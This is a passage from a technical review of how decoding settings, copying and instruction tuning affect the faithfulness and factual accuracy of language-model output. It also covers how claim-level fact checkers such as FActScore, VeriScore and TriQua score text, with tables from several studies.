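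Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, used coverage to work out how much copying alone can improve faithfulness. One of their two datasets was Gigaword, in which the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article. They sorted the training examples by the coverage of the human-written headlines, divided them into four groups and trained a BART model on each. The four models copy to different degrees, but nothing else in their training encourages faithfulness. Three people judged each model's headlines for 200 articles.

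The last column of the table shows the faithfulness that copying alone would give at the same coverage, estimated by linear interpolation between the four models' results.

| Model | Coverage | Judged faithful | Expected from copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the least copied quarter | 50.25% | 71.83% | – |
| Second quarter | 60.57% | 79.50% | – |
| Third quarter | 73.64% | 86.67% | – |
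| Most copied quarter | 86.94% | 89.17% | – |
| Trained on everything | 76.12% | 83.33% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.55% | 87.17% | 87.8% |
| DAE-based training | 78.23% | 86.33% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.58% | 84.17% | 81.7% |

Loss truncation drops the training examples that are hardest for the model to predict, and DAE-based training uses only the words that the DAE measure accepts. Both methods were three or four points more faithful than the ordinary model, but they also copied more, and neither did better than copying alone would. On the second collection, how-to instructions from the website WikiHow, only DAE-based training did better than copying alone would.

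Ladhak and colleagues' own method, the selector, takes one headline from each of the four models and picks the least copied one that a trained classifier accepts as faithful. It copied less than the ordinary model, and on both collections its faithfulness was above the level expected from copying. On Gigaword the margin was about 2.5 points, which is modest for 200 articles. When human judgements replaced the classifier, 98% of the chosen headlines were faithful, and their coverage was only 63.55%. The four candidates therefore nearly always included a faithful headline that did not copy heavily.

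These experiments changed the training, so they don't show whether greedy decoding beats top-p only because it copies more. Wan and colleagues found that the more faithful decoding strategies tended to copy more, but they did not compare strategies at the same level of copying.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, changed the amount of copying during decoding. For each copied run of $l$ words, they multiplied the probability of the summary by

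$$2^{-l^2/h^2}.$$

With $h = 4$, a copied run of four words halves the probability and a run of eight divides it by sixteen. Using the inverse of this factor rewards copying instead. Copying was measured with MINT, which is 100% minus an average of several kinds of overlap with the source, so a higher score means less copying.

With ordinary decoding, people judged 91.2% of BART's CNN/DM summaries consistent with the article, compared with 45.3% of its XSum summaries. The CNN/DM model also copied far more, with a MINT score of 17.6% against 80.8% for XSum (lower scores mean more copying). Penalising copying raised the CNN/DM score to 70.8% and reduced consistency to 76.7%, while rewarding it lowered the XSum score to 74.5% and increased consistency to 51.7%. Copying explains part of the gap between the two collections, but 25 points remain at roughly equal levels of copying. XSum's unsupported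 reference summaries are a likely cause of the rest.

### Decoding with a faithfulness score

Wan and colleagues proposed two ways to make beam search more faithful. The simpler one, ranking, returns whichever of the ten finished summaries kept by beam search has the highest faithfulness score. The score is a weighted sum of the four automatic measures, with weights fitted to human judgements. Ranking can help because beam search often finds a more faithful summary than the one it ranks first.

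The other method, lookahead, uses the score while the summary is still being written. At each step it takes the five most probable next tokens, completes the summary greedily from each, and scores the completed versions against the article. If $h$ is the BS-Fact score of the completed summary and $w$ is a weight, each candidate token $y_t$ receives

$$f(y_t) = \log P(y_{1:t} \mid x) + w \, h,$$

where $x$ is the article and $y_{1:t}$ the summary up to and including that token. Take $w = 55$, the value used for XSum, and suppose "World" has a probability of 0.5 and "British" 0.3. If the completed summaries score 0.89 and 0.91, the totals are

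$$\log 0.5 + 55 \times 0.89 \approx 48.26, \qquad \log 0.3 + 55 \times 0.91 \approx 48.85,$$

and "British" wins. The weight has to be large because BS-Fact scores lie close together. Completing the summary also matters. When Wan and colleagues scored only the unfinished text, faithfulness hardly improved.

| Strategy on XSum | DAE errors | No error, according to people | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
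| Greedy decoding | 65.35 | 45.0% | 0.39 |
| Beam search | 63.49 | 43.5% | – |
| Beam search with ranking | 51.48 | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 50.04 | 56.5% | 3.00 |

The time for ranking comes from a version that used only BS-Fact. The human ratings are better evidence than the DAE scores, because ranking selects summaries partly by their DAE score. On CNN/DM both methods reached 98.5%, but beam search already reached 98.0%, so there was little room to improve. People also chose the lookahead summaries as the most informative on both collections, so the method did not become faithful by leaving things out.

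Decoding with lookahead is slow, so Wan and colleagues trained a new BART model on summaries produced that way. With greedy decoding, this model took 0.49 seconds per summary. Its DAE error rate was 58.02, about halfway between the rates for ordinary greedy decoding and the lookahead version that produced its training summaries.

Lookahead also increased copying. Compared with beam search, it raised the share of error-free XSum summaries by 30% in relative terms and lowered the MINT score by 7%. These percentages are on different scales, so Wan and colleagues' observation that the gain is four times the loss does not show how much of the gain came from copying. Dreyer and colleagues' experiment allows a rough estimate. Their reward for copying lowered MINT by a similar proportion, from 80.8% to 74.5%, and raised consistency by 6.4 points, about half of lookahead's 13. An even stronger reward,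 which lowered MINT to 55.8%, raised consistency only to 53.7%. The raters and articles were different, but lookahead seems to have done more than increase copying. Adding MINT to the lookahead score restored some of the lost originality in wording but slightly reduced faithfulness.

### When the source is wrong

All these methods reward agreement with the article, including its mistakes. Take again the article with the wrong date for the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and suppose it contains the sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1931." Here are three possible summaries:

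| Summary | Coverage | Density | Faithful | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1931. | 100% | 7.0 | Yes | No |
| The Sydney Harbour Bridge dates from 1931. | 71% | 2.4 | Yes | No |
| The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. | 86% | 5.1 | No | Yes |

The first summary copies the source's mistake verbatim, the second rewords it and the third corrects it. A method that chooses summaries by their faithfulness to the source should reject the third, the only true one, even if all three copied the same amount of text.

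Long and colleagues found the same effect when they used 365 examples to train Llama 3 8B to prefer answers that copy from a supplied passage. On questions where the passage contradicted the facts, the model gave the passage's answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best earlier method. Following the passage this closely is useful when the passage is more up to date than the model's training data, but harmful when the passage is wrong.

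Checking only against the source can also penalise true additions. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On science news, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the article was the only reference, but came out ahead when the check used outside sources.

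### Newer models and supplied documents

Random sampling still reduces faithfulness in some newer models, though by less. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) scored XSum summaries from 0 to 100 for how well the article supported them. BART scored 58.9 with greedy decoding and 19.2 with random sampling, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 83.6 and 67.3. Beam search scored slightly higher than greedy decoding for both models. The random sampling had no top-p cut-off, so top-p would probably produce smaller gaps.

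With the strongest models and ordinary settings, greedy decoding and top-p sampling produce almost equally faithful summaries. Liu and colleagues had people compare human and model summaries of 120 texts. For faithfulness, the raters preferred the human summary 68% of the time against greedy decoding, and 69% against top-p at 0.95 with a temperature of either 0.3 or 0.7. This is probably because these models assign so much probability to the right name or number that top-p seldom leaves an alternative to draw.

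Temperature may matter more for errors of scope, where a summary turns a limited finding, such as one about the patients in a trial, into a general statement. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) estimate that the odds of this were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. If half the summaries at 0.7 contained such a statement, about 19% would at 0.

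Results are more mixed when models answer questions from documents. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 models at four temperatures. A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases. But when questions concerned people or things that the documents never mentioned, most models invented fewer answers at higher temperatures. As with the capital of Tanzania, the models may have ranked an invented answer above the correct reply, which was that the documents do not say.

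## Instruction-tuned models: errors that survive a change of decoding

A different decoding strategy can change an answer only if the model gives an alternative enough probability to be chosen. Instruction-tuned models, such as chat assistants, often give alternatives almost none. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found at least ten times as many near-certain wrong answers after tuning. Most of these errors stayed the same under top-p sampling.

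### Near-certain errors before and after tuning

The models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues asked each one 22,267 short factual questions and decoded every answer greedily. Of these, 12,509 questions came from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works, and the rest came from TriviaQA. Software compared each answer with the names listed for the correct answer in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database.

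For an answer of $n$ tokens to a question $x$, the average token probability is

$$\bar p = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/n},$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. A high-confidence error is a wrong answer with $\bar p$ of at least 0.95. For example, the tuned Qwen3 8B named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan, with an average probability of 0.987. The capital is Regina. Saskatoon is the province's largest city, so the mistake is like answering Dar es Salaam for Tanzania, but with nearly all the probability on the wrong name.

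The first two columns of figures give high-confidence errors as a share of all answers. The last two, calculated from the published counts, give the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong.

| Model | Errors, base | Errors, tuned | Wrong when confident, base | Wrong when confident, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.4% | 6.1% | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.2% | 7.9% | 3% | 26% |
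| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 2.7% | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.5% | 9.3% | 4% | 23% |

Instruction tuning made the models more confident in general. Mistral 7B's high-confidence correct answers rose from 2,378 to 4,133, but its high-confidence errors rose much faster proportionally, from 97 to 1,366. The base models were much better calibrated than the tuned ones.

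Two people checked 500 of the errors and confirmed that 493 were false. In 44% of the errors, the model named something else from the same narrow subject, such as Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré as the author of a spy novel. In another 32%, it chose a better-known or more typical example, as with Saskatoon.

The paper reports 1,768 high-confidence errors for the tuned Qwen3 8B in its main results, but 924 in a breakdown by question set. Accuracy also falls after tuning in the main results but rises in the breakdown. High-confidence errors increase at least tenfold in both, so the increase is well supported, but its exact size and tuning's effect on accuracy are uncertain.

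### Drawing the answers again

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 high-confidence errors from the tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B and drew ten new answers to each question at several settings.

| Setting | Same wrong answer, Mistral | Same wrong answer, Qwen | Right answer, Mistral | Right answer, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
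| Temperature 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p at 0.9 | 67.8% | 71.9% | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

With top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7, about 70% of the errors persisted. When an answer changed, it usually became another wrong answer. Even the small share of right answers overstates the benefit of sampling, because every greedy answer in this set was wrong and sampling had no right answers to lose. Across all the questions, the tuned Mistral gave three times as many high-confidence right answers as wrong ones, and sampling would sometimes replace those right answers with wrong ones.

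The right answer rarely appeared because the model usually ranked it low. Huang and colleagues checked the rank of the right answer's first token when the model made a high-confidence error. On PopQA, the median rank was 42 for Mistral and 16 for Qwen. On the better-known facts in TriviaQA, it was 6 for Mistral and 5 for Qwen. Even when the right token ranked between second and fifth, it was typically 90 to 200 times less probable than the top-ranked token.

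### When greedy decoding and top-p choose alike

As in the locked loops, top-p sampling at 0.9 picks the same token as greedy decoding once that token's probability reaches 0.9, or about 0.82 before a temperature of 0.7 is applied. This is why so many near-certain errors survive a switch to top-p.

The resampling results are open to question because of the same arithmetic. If the tokens in a three-token answer have an average probability of 0.95, their combined probability is $0.95^3 \approx 0.857$, so no single token can be below that. At a temperature of 0.7, top-p at 0.9 could not change any of them, and the answer should be the same every time. A longer answer can have the same average but include a much less probable token. In a ten-token answer, one token can have a probability of only 0.60 if the other nine are certain, and top-p could then choose a different token at that position.

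Longer answers may therefore account for some of the changes, but a change rate of nearly a third looks high for questions that ask only for a name. The true rate may be lower, because the paper describes the 68.4% in two ways. The main text calls it the share of errors that stayed the same over repeated draws, and the appendix calls it the share of draws that repeated the error. If it means that 68.4% of the errors came back in all ten draws, then about 96% of individual draws repeated the error, which fits the probabilities better. Top-p sampling would then remove even fewer of these errors than the table suggests.

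### Why comparing several answers misses these errors

Disagreement among sampled answers is a useful sign of doubt only when the probability is spread out. In the Tanzania example, where Dar es Salaam had a probability of 0.60, ten unrestricted draws would all give that answer only 0.6% of the time. If a wrong answer instead has a probability of 0.98, all ten draws will give it 82% of the time. The same is true of a right answer with that probability, so agreement shows how concentrated the probabilities are but not whether the answer is true.

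Huang and colleagues scored several detectors by how often they rated a randomly chosen error as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread, scored 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on tuned ones.

They also tested detectors only on answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95:

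| Detector | Mistral 7B, tuned | Qwen3 8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten draws | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Average token probability | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Entropy of the final probabilities | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Sampling did poorly partly because only near-certain answers were chosen, and repeated samples of these rarely disagree. An answer with a probability of 0.96 is somewhat more likely to be wrong than one at 0.999, but in either case ten draws will usually all give the same answer. Using the probabilities to filter answers brought only a small gain. Discarding the fifth of these answers with the highest entropy raised the accuracy of the rest from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen.

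Changing the prompt had a larger effect on Qwen. Huang and colleagues instructed it to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident, which eliminated 75% of its high-confidence errors but also 35% of its high-confidence correct answers. The same instruction eliminated only 8% of Mistral's errors. When they put the correct facts in Mistral's prompt, so that it only had to copy the answer, it still got 32% of these questions wrong.

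### Tuning or chat formatting

People normally query a tuned model through a chat format, with markers that separate the user's message from the reply. To test whether the format itself makes the model more confident, Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models a prompt without those markers. The table shows the number of high-confidence errors. Its last column, calculated from these counts, shows how much of the increase over the base model remained without the chat format.

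| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare prompt | Rise that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

They conclude that changes to the models' parameters account for most of the rise. The counts barely support this for Mistral and contradict it for the other two models. Removing the chat format cut the errors by 47% to 83%.

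The comparison is also flawed because the prompts differed. The paper describes the bare prompt as identical to the one for the base models, but its appendix shows that the base models also received two worked examples and an instruction to give only the name, while the tuned models received just the question. Without the instruction, the tuned models may have phrased their answers differently, which would affect the average probability. Even without chat formatting, tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many high-confidence errors as base models, so chat formatting is probably not the whole cause.

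Better evidence for the effect of training comes from Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the model after each stage of tuning.

| Stage | High-confidence errors | High-confidence right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28% | 6.49% |
| Trained to imitate example answers | 1.16% | 13.25% |
| Trained on preferences between answers | 2.79% | 21.29% |
| Trained with rewards for checkable answers | 3.83% | 24.62% |

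Answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so length cannot explain the rise. The last three versions are all tuned models, so formatting probably doesn't explain the increase from 1.16% to 3.83%.

Huang and colleagues trace part of this increase to the method of preference training, direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. Let $\Delta$ be how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. For each pair, the model's penalty is

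$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed setting. The penalty is 0.31 when $\beta\Delta = 1$ and 0.018 when $\beta\Delta = 4$, but it never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps rewarding a wider gap, though less and less strongly, even if the model has no knowledge that would justify it.

Their remedy caps $\beta\Delta$, with a lower cap where the original model was less certain. They started from the tuned Mistral 7B, which made 1,615 high-confidence errors, and trained it for ten passes over the same pairs. After eight passes, the model made 2,409 such errors with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the cap. After one pass, the difference was only 39 errors. The cap therefore mainly protects against too much preference training and removes few of the errors that a tuned model already makes.

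### Longer answers and supplied documents

Temperature also had little effect in two tests of newer models, one with long answers and one with questions about a supplied text. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held three-turn conversations with models about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and told the models to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge searched the web, read the sources and counted a claim as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support it. For programming, the researchers counted responses that used a non-existent package or function.

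In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) asked 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia excerpts. Each prompt contained the excerpt, so the model could find the answer there instead of recalling it. They averaged three runs at each temperature above zero.

| Model and measure | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 or 0.6 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, hallucinations | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
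| Claude Opus 4.5, hallucinations | 60.0% | – | 59.6% |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct, right answers | 69.67% | 69.42% | 68.81% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, right answers | 91.67% | 91.61% | 91.00% |

In Fan and colleagues' test, the largest difference between temperatures was 0.4 percentage points. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 search the web lowered its rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. GLM-4.7's rate on legal questions varied more with temperature but showed no consistent trend. It was 67.7% at a temperature of zero, 64.6% at 0.6 and 69.4% at 1.

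An average error rate can stay the same even when individual answers change. For example, a higher temperature might correct fifty claims and make fifty others false. Huang and colleagues followed the same errors through repeated draws, so their results are more direct evidence that particular falsehoods persist. Fan and colleagues found that, for two strong models writing at length, setting the temperature to zero did not make the text as a whole more reliable.

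The declines in Tighidet and colleagues' test are small but consistent. OLMo-3's drop of 0.86 points amounts to about ten questions, well within the margin of error. Accuracy also fell slightly for both models in a second version of the test, which replaced the names, dates and numbers in the excerpts with invented ones. Greedy decoding may therefore have a slight advantage. The invented details lowered accuracy by about three points at every temperature, several times the effect of changing the temperature.

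### When temperature does change the answer

Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, found a much larger effect. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, four emergency cases and asked for a leading diagnosis and two alternatives. They ran each case 250 times at each of five temperatures. When the prompt included the physical examination results, the leading diagnosis was right every time at a temperature of zero and 89.4% of the time at 1. The average number of different diagnoses per case rose from 4.5 to about 26.

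The loss varied by diagnosis. GPT-4o always identified carbon monoxide poisoning, but its accuracy on ascending cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts, fell from 100% to 70.4%. At a temperature of 1 without a cut-off, these rates roughly match the model's probabilities, so greedy decoding produced the correct diagnosis of cholangitis every time even though its probability was only about 0.70.

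Four cases are too few to show that a temperature of zero makes diagnosis more accurate in general. GPT-4o's top answer happened to be right in all four, so randomness could only lower its accuracy. The reverse was true in Huang and colleagues' resampling test, where every top answer was wrong and randomness could only help. A fair estimate requires a mix of cases chosen without regard to whether the greedy answer was right.

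Very high temperatures can damage even answers that are almost certain. In *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, Windisch, Dennstädt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to read summaries of 996 clinical trials and return the number of participants randomly assigned to treatments in each. An answer is usable if it is a single number. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, counts unusable answers as failures.

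| Temperature | Usable answers | Usable answers within 1% of the truth | All answers within 1% of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 94.1% | 93% |
| 1.0 | 98.8% | 93.7% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 98.7% | 93.4% | 92% |
| 1.75 | 95.6% | 94.2% | 90% |
| 2.0 | 89.2% | 95.3% | 85% |

Some of the unusable answers began with the right number and then turned into nonsense in several languages. Among the usable answers, accuracy was highest at a temperature of 2. Windisch and colleagues suspect that the harder summaries were more likely to produce nonsense and so were left out of the calculation.

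The long list of improbable tokens explains why the damage appears suddenly, and only at high temperatures. For example, if the right token has a probability of 0.9999 and 10,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.0001 equally, the right token still has a probability of about 96% at a temperature of 1.5, but only 50% at 2. Each wrong token is still very unlikely at 2, but together they have the other 50%. Top-p at 0.9 would remove all the wrong tokens at 1.5 but keep most of them at 2, because the right token no longer reaches 0.9 by itself.

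### What developers allow and advise

Like users of the Claude Fable models, Fan and colleagues, writing in February 2026, could not choose greedy decoding for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models, because they could not set the temperature and had to use the default. They also left Google's Gemini 3 models at the default of 1.0, which Google strongly recommends. Google warns that a lower temperature may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. Google's advice contradicts the common advice to use a temperature of zero for factual work, but it fits the evidence that greedy decoding makes reasoning models more likely to loop.

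Anthropic has gradually restricted the sampling settings that developers can change. In its migration guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it told developers to set temperature or top-p, but not both. Fan and colleagues could still run Claude Opus 4.5 at temperatures of 0 and 1. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as no longer supported for Claude Opus 4.7. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same restriction.

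OpenRouter ignores unsupported settings rather than rejecting the request. A developer who sets the temperature to zero on a model that does not support that setting may therefore wrongly believe that it is using greedy decoding. Comparing temperatures of 0 and 1 on that model would show no real difference in accuracy, because both runs would use the same decoding.

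## Judging whether a short generated text is true

Every accuracy figure for a decoding strategy depends on how a person or program judged which statements were true. This judging takes several steps, and changing one step can change the score more than switching from sampling to greedy decoding does.

### From a text to a score

The judge first decides what counts as a claim. "Paris is lovely in spring" is an opinion and "Learn more here" is an instruction, so most methods drop both. Other sentences contain several claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people split biographies written by ChatGPT into separate claims. The sentences averaged 4.4 claims each, and 40% of them mixed supported claims with unsupported ones.

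Each claim then has to make sense by itself, so a program replaces pronouns with names, which can introduce errors. In the Wikipedia study, Massarelli and colleagues used a program that also replaced an opening "The" and the noun after it with the subject of the page. This works for "The princess", but applied literally it turns "The marriage ended in 1978" into "Princess Margaret ended in 1978".

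The third step is to find evidence, which may come from one chosen page, the whole of Wikipedia or a web search. The judge then labels each claim. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four labels (supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual) and counts only supported claims as successes. Massarelli and colleagues' precision score leaves out undecided sentences. If a text has three supported claims, one false claim and one that nobody can verify, it scores 60% by the first rule and 75% by the second.

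The last step is averaging. FActScore takes the supported share of each text and averages over the texts:

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S_i}{C_i},$$

where text $i$ has $C_i$ claims, of which the reference supports $S_i$, and $N$ counts only the texts in which the model did not decline to answer. Suppose one text makes a single true claim and another makes nine claims, three of them true. The average over texts is 67%, but only four of the ten claims are true.

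### Two claims or four

*TriQua* uses a two-sentence text about France to show how methods differ in splitting text into claims. The first sentence says that France is in Europe, and the second gives its 2026 population as 64.5 million, excluding the overseas departments. VeriScore keeps each sentence whole and finds two claims. RefChecker finds four: that France is in Europe, that its population is 64.5 million, that this figure is for 2026, and that it excludes the overseas departments.

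Now suppose the text contains one error, and the checker rejects every claim that includes it.

| Error in the text | Judged as a whole | Two claims | Four claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Wrong population | 0% | 50% | 25% |

The wrong population lowers the score more under the four-way split because three of the claims repeat it. *TriQua*'s own method counts the core statement and each qualification as separate units without repeating the number, so it should give 75% in both cases.

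Programs that split a text into claims rarely misstate it. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand and found one that misrepresented its source and 13 that needed the surrounding text to make sense. But claims have no standard size. From the same 200 long responses, RefChecker extracted 5,198 claims and VeriScore 10,686. People also don't always agree on whether a split is good. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), three specialists judged splits by five criteria, and all three gave the same verdict 74% to 93% of the time, depending on the criterion.

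It can be better to judge a short claim whole than to split it into parts. *TriQua* reports a test that supplied the evidence with each claim. The larger of two Qwen models scored 86.2 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, when it judged claims whole, and between 81.1 and 85.9 with the three splitting methods. The gap was wider with the smaller model. Splitting makes a checker stricter, because rejecting any part means rejecting the whole claim. If a checker correctly accepts each true part 95% of the time, a true claim in four parts passes only $0.95^4$, or 81%, of the time.

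### How many errors a checker finds

Massarelli and colleagues compared their automatic checker's verdicts with human judgements. The checker correctly labelled 45.66% of the sentences that people judged supported, but only 5.78% of those they judged refuted. People agreed with 81% of its "supported" verdicts and 53% of its "refuted" ones.

Suppose a strategy produces 40 true and 40 false sentences. At these rates, the checker finds about 18 of the true ones and 2 of the false ones. Ignoring sentences that it puts in the wrong class, the apparent precision is

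$$\frac{0.4566 \times 40}{0.4566 \times 40 + 0.0578 \times 40} \approx 89\%,$$

when the true figure is 50%. A better strategy with 60 true and 20 false sentences would appear to have a precision of 96%, so a real difference of 25 points would look like one of 7.

Fixed error rates like these should make strategies look more alike. But in the study, greedy decoding's lead over top-k was much larger when the checker judged the texts than when people did. The checker's error rates therefore probably differed between greedy and top-k texts, although people judged only a fifth of the prompts. Massarelli and colleagues note that the checker favours wording that overlaps with Wikipedia. This preference can't easily explain the larger lead, because the small model's texts overlapped with Wikipedia about as much under greedy decoding as under top-k with $k = 2$.

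The human judgements were not perfectly consistent. Agreement between the annotators was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two people would agree on 35% of sentences by chance, a kappa of 0.66 means they actually agree on about 78%. The annotators disagreed most over sentences whose final verdict was "undecided". On average, 65% of them chose that verdict, compared with 81% for "supported" and 78% for "refuted".

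Newer checkers can also miss most of the errors. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested methods on about 5,000 sentences that people had labelled. When GPT-4o-mini read ten search results per sentence, it accepted 94.5% of the supported sentences but caught only 16.1% of the unsupported ones. Its overall accuracy was 79%, slightly below what a checker would score by approving everything, because about four-fifths of the sentences were supported. Using twenty search results lowered the share of errors caught to 10.9%, apparently because the extra material was a distraction. Picking out the doubtful parts of a sentence and searching again for those raised the share to 52.0%.

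### Experts, crowd workers and missing names

Lee and colleagues checked their two FactualityPrompts measures against human judgements of 200 continuations. Two crowd workers and one expert, who was an author of the paper, marked each continuation as factual if they could find support for it in Wikipedia. The table shows the correlations, which are negative for entity error because text with more errors should be less factual.

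| Human judgement | Entailment ratio | Named-entity error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 0.81 | −0.77 |
| Majority of the three | 0.47 | −0.46 |

The entailment ratio shares 66% of its variation with the expert's judgments and 22% with the majority's, as measured by the squared correlation. The majority can differ from the expert only when both crowd workers disagree with the expert, so that must have happened fairly often. The expert spent longer on each text and may well have been right. But the expert was one person from the team that designed the measures, so agreement with the expert is weak evidence that the measures are valid.

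The entity measure can also penalise a true statement, because it looks for names on only one Wikipedia page. In an example from Min and colleagues' study, PerplexityAI, an assistant that searches the web, wrote that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*, a Romanian newspaper. Wikipedia's page on the newspaper confirms this, but its page on Arbore does not mention it. If Arbore's page were the only reference, one of the sentence's two names would be missing from it, and the sentence would have an entity error of 50% despite being true.

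Human annotators made the same mistake and marked the claim as unsupported. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 of PerplexityAI's rejected claims and found three such errors. The annotators had rejected seven others because Wikipedia did not mention something it would be expected to mention if it were true. This reasoning is fairly safe for a well-known actor's films but much less safe for gifts to charity, the subject of one of the rejected claims.

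### Claim-by-claim checking since FActScore

Min and colleagues built FActScore on biographies because these contain many specific claims that can be checked against Wikipedia. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. Two annotators labelling the same biographies agreed 96% of the time on text by InstructGPT, 90% on text by ChatGPT and 88% on text by PerplexityAI.

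Because human checking cost about four dollars per biography, Min and colleagues also automated it. These are the scores from people and from two automatic checkers, both of which retrieved passages from Wikipedia:

| Writer of the biographies | People | Checker using LLaMA | Checker using ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 41.1 | 47.6 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 58.7 | 65.1 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 61.6 | 72.3 |

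The paper's headline error is below two points, but neither checker achieves that for all three writers, so one has to know which checker suits which writer. A small error in the average can also hide many wrong labels. If a checker wrongly accepts ten claims in a hundred and wrongly rejects ten others, the score is exactly right despite the twenty wrong labels. ChatGPT labelled individual claims more accurately than the other checker, but most of its mistakes were approvals of unsupported claims, so they inflated the score instead of cancelling out.

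Later methods changed where the evidence comes from and how large each claim is. SAFE (2024) searches the web for each claim but reads only the snippets that the search engine returns. Fan and colleagues point out that a true claim can look unsupported when the proof is further down the page, and their own judge reads whole pages and PDF files. They compared judges' verdicts on whether a cited source supported a claim with the consensus of two postgraduates.

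| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One postgraduate with the other | 92.5% |
| Fan and colleagues' judge with both | 87.9% |
| A commercial model with web search with both | 84.9% |
| SAFE with both | 81.8% |

The comparison covered only about 120 claims, so the lead over SAFE amounts to roughly seven claims.

*TriQua* compared scores from three methods with human scores for 157 biographies, using five models as checkers. The correlations were 0.89 to 0.91 for *TriQua*, 0.88 to 0.89 for VeriScore and 0.86 to 0.90 for RefChecker, so these methods are good at telling better biographies from worse ones. But even *TriQua* was off by about eight points on a typical biography, which is a large error when two decoding strategies differ by only two or three points.

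Wang and colleagues found a similar plateau. They measured balanced accuracy on 2,468 sentences that all the methods covered. This measure averages the success rates for each label, so a checker gains nothing by always choosing the most common label. With two labels, their new method scored 73.8% and VeriScore 74.4%. The new method scored higher only when the methods also had to distinguish false sentences from unverifiable ones, with 57.1% to VeriScore's 51.8%.

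Judging whether a short answer is true is much easier when the judge already has the correct answer. In *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave a model the question, the correct answer and the evidence, and had it label 1,602 short answers as hallucinations or not. Four students agreed with 97.4% of its "hallucination" labels and 99.0% of the others, though they were reviewing labels the model had already assigned.

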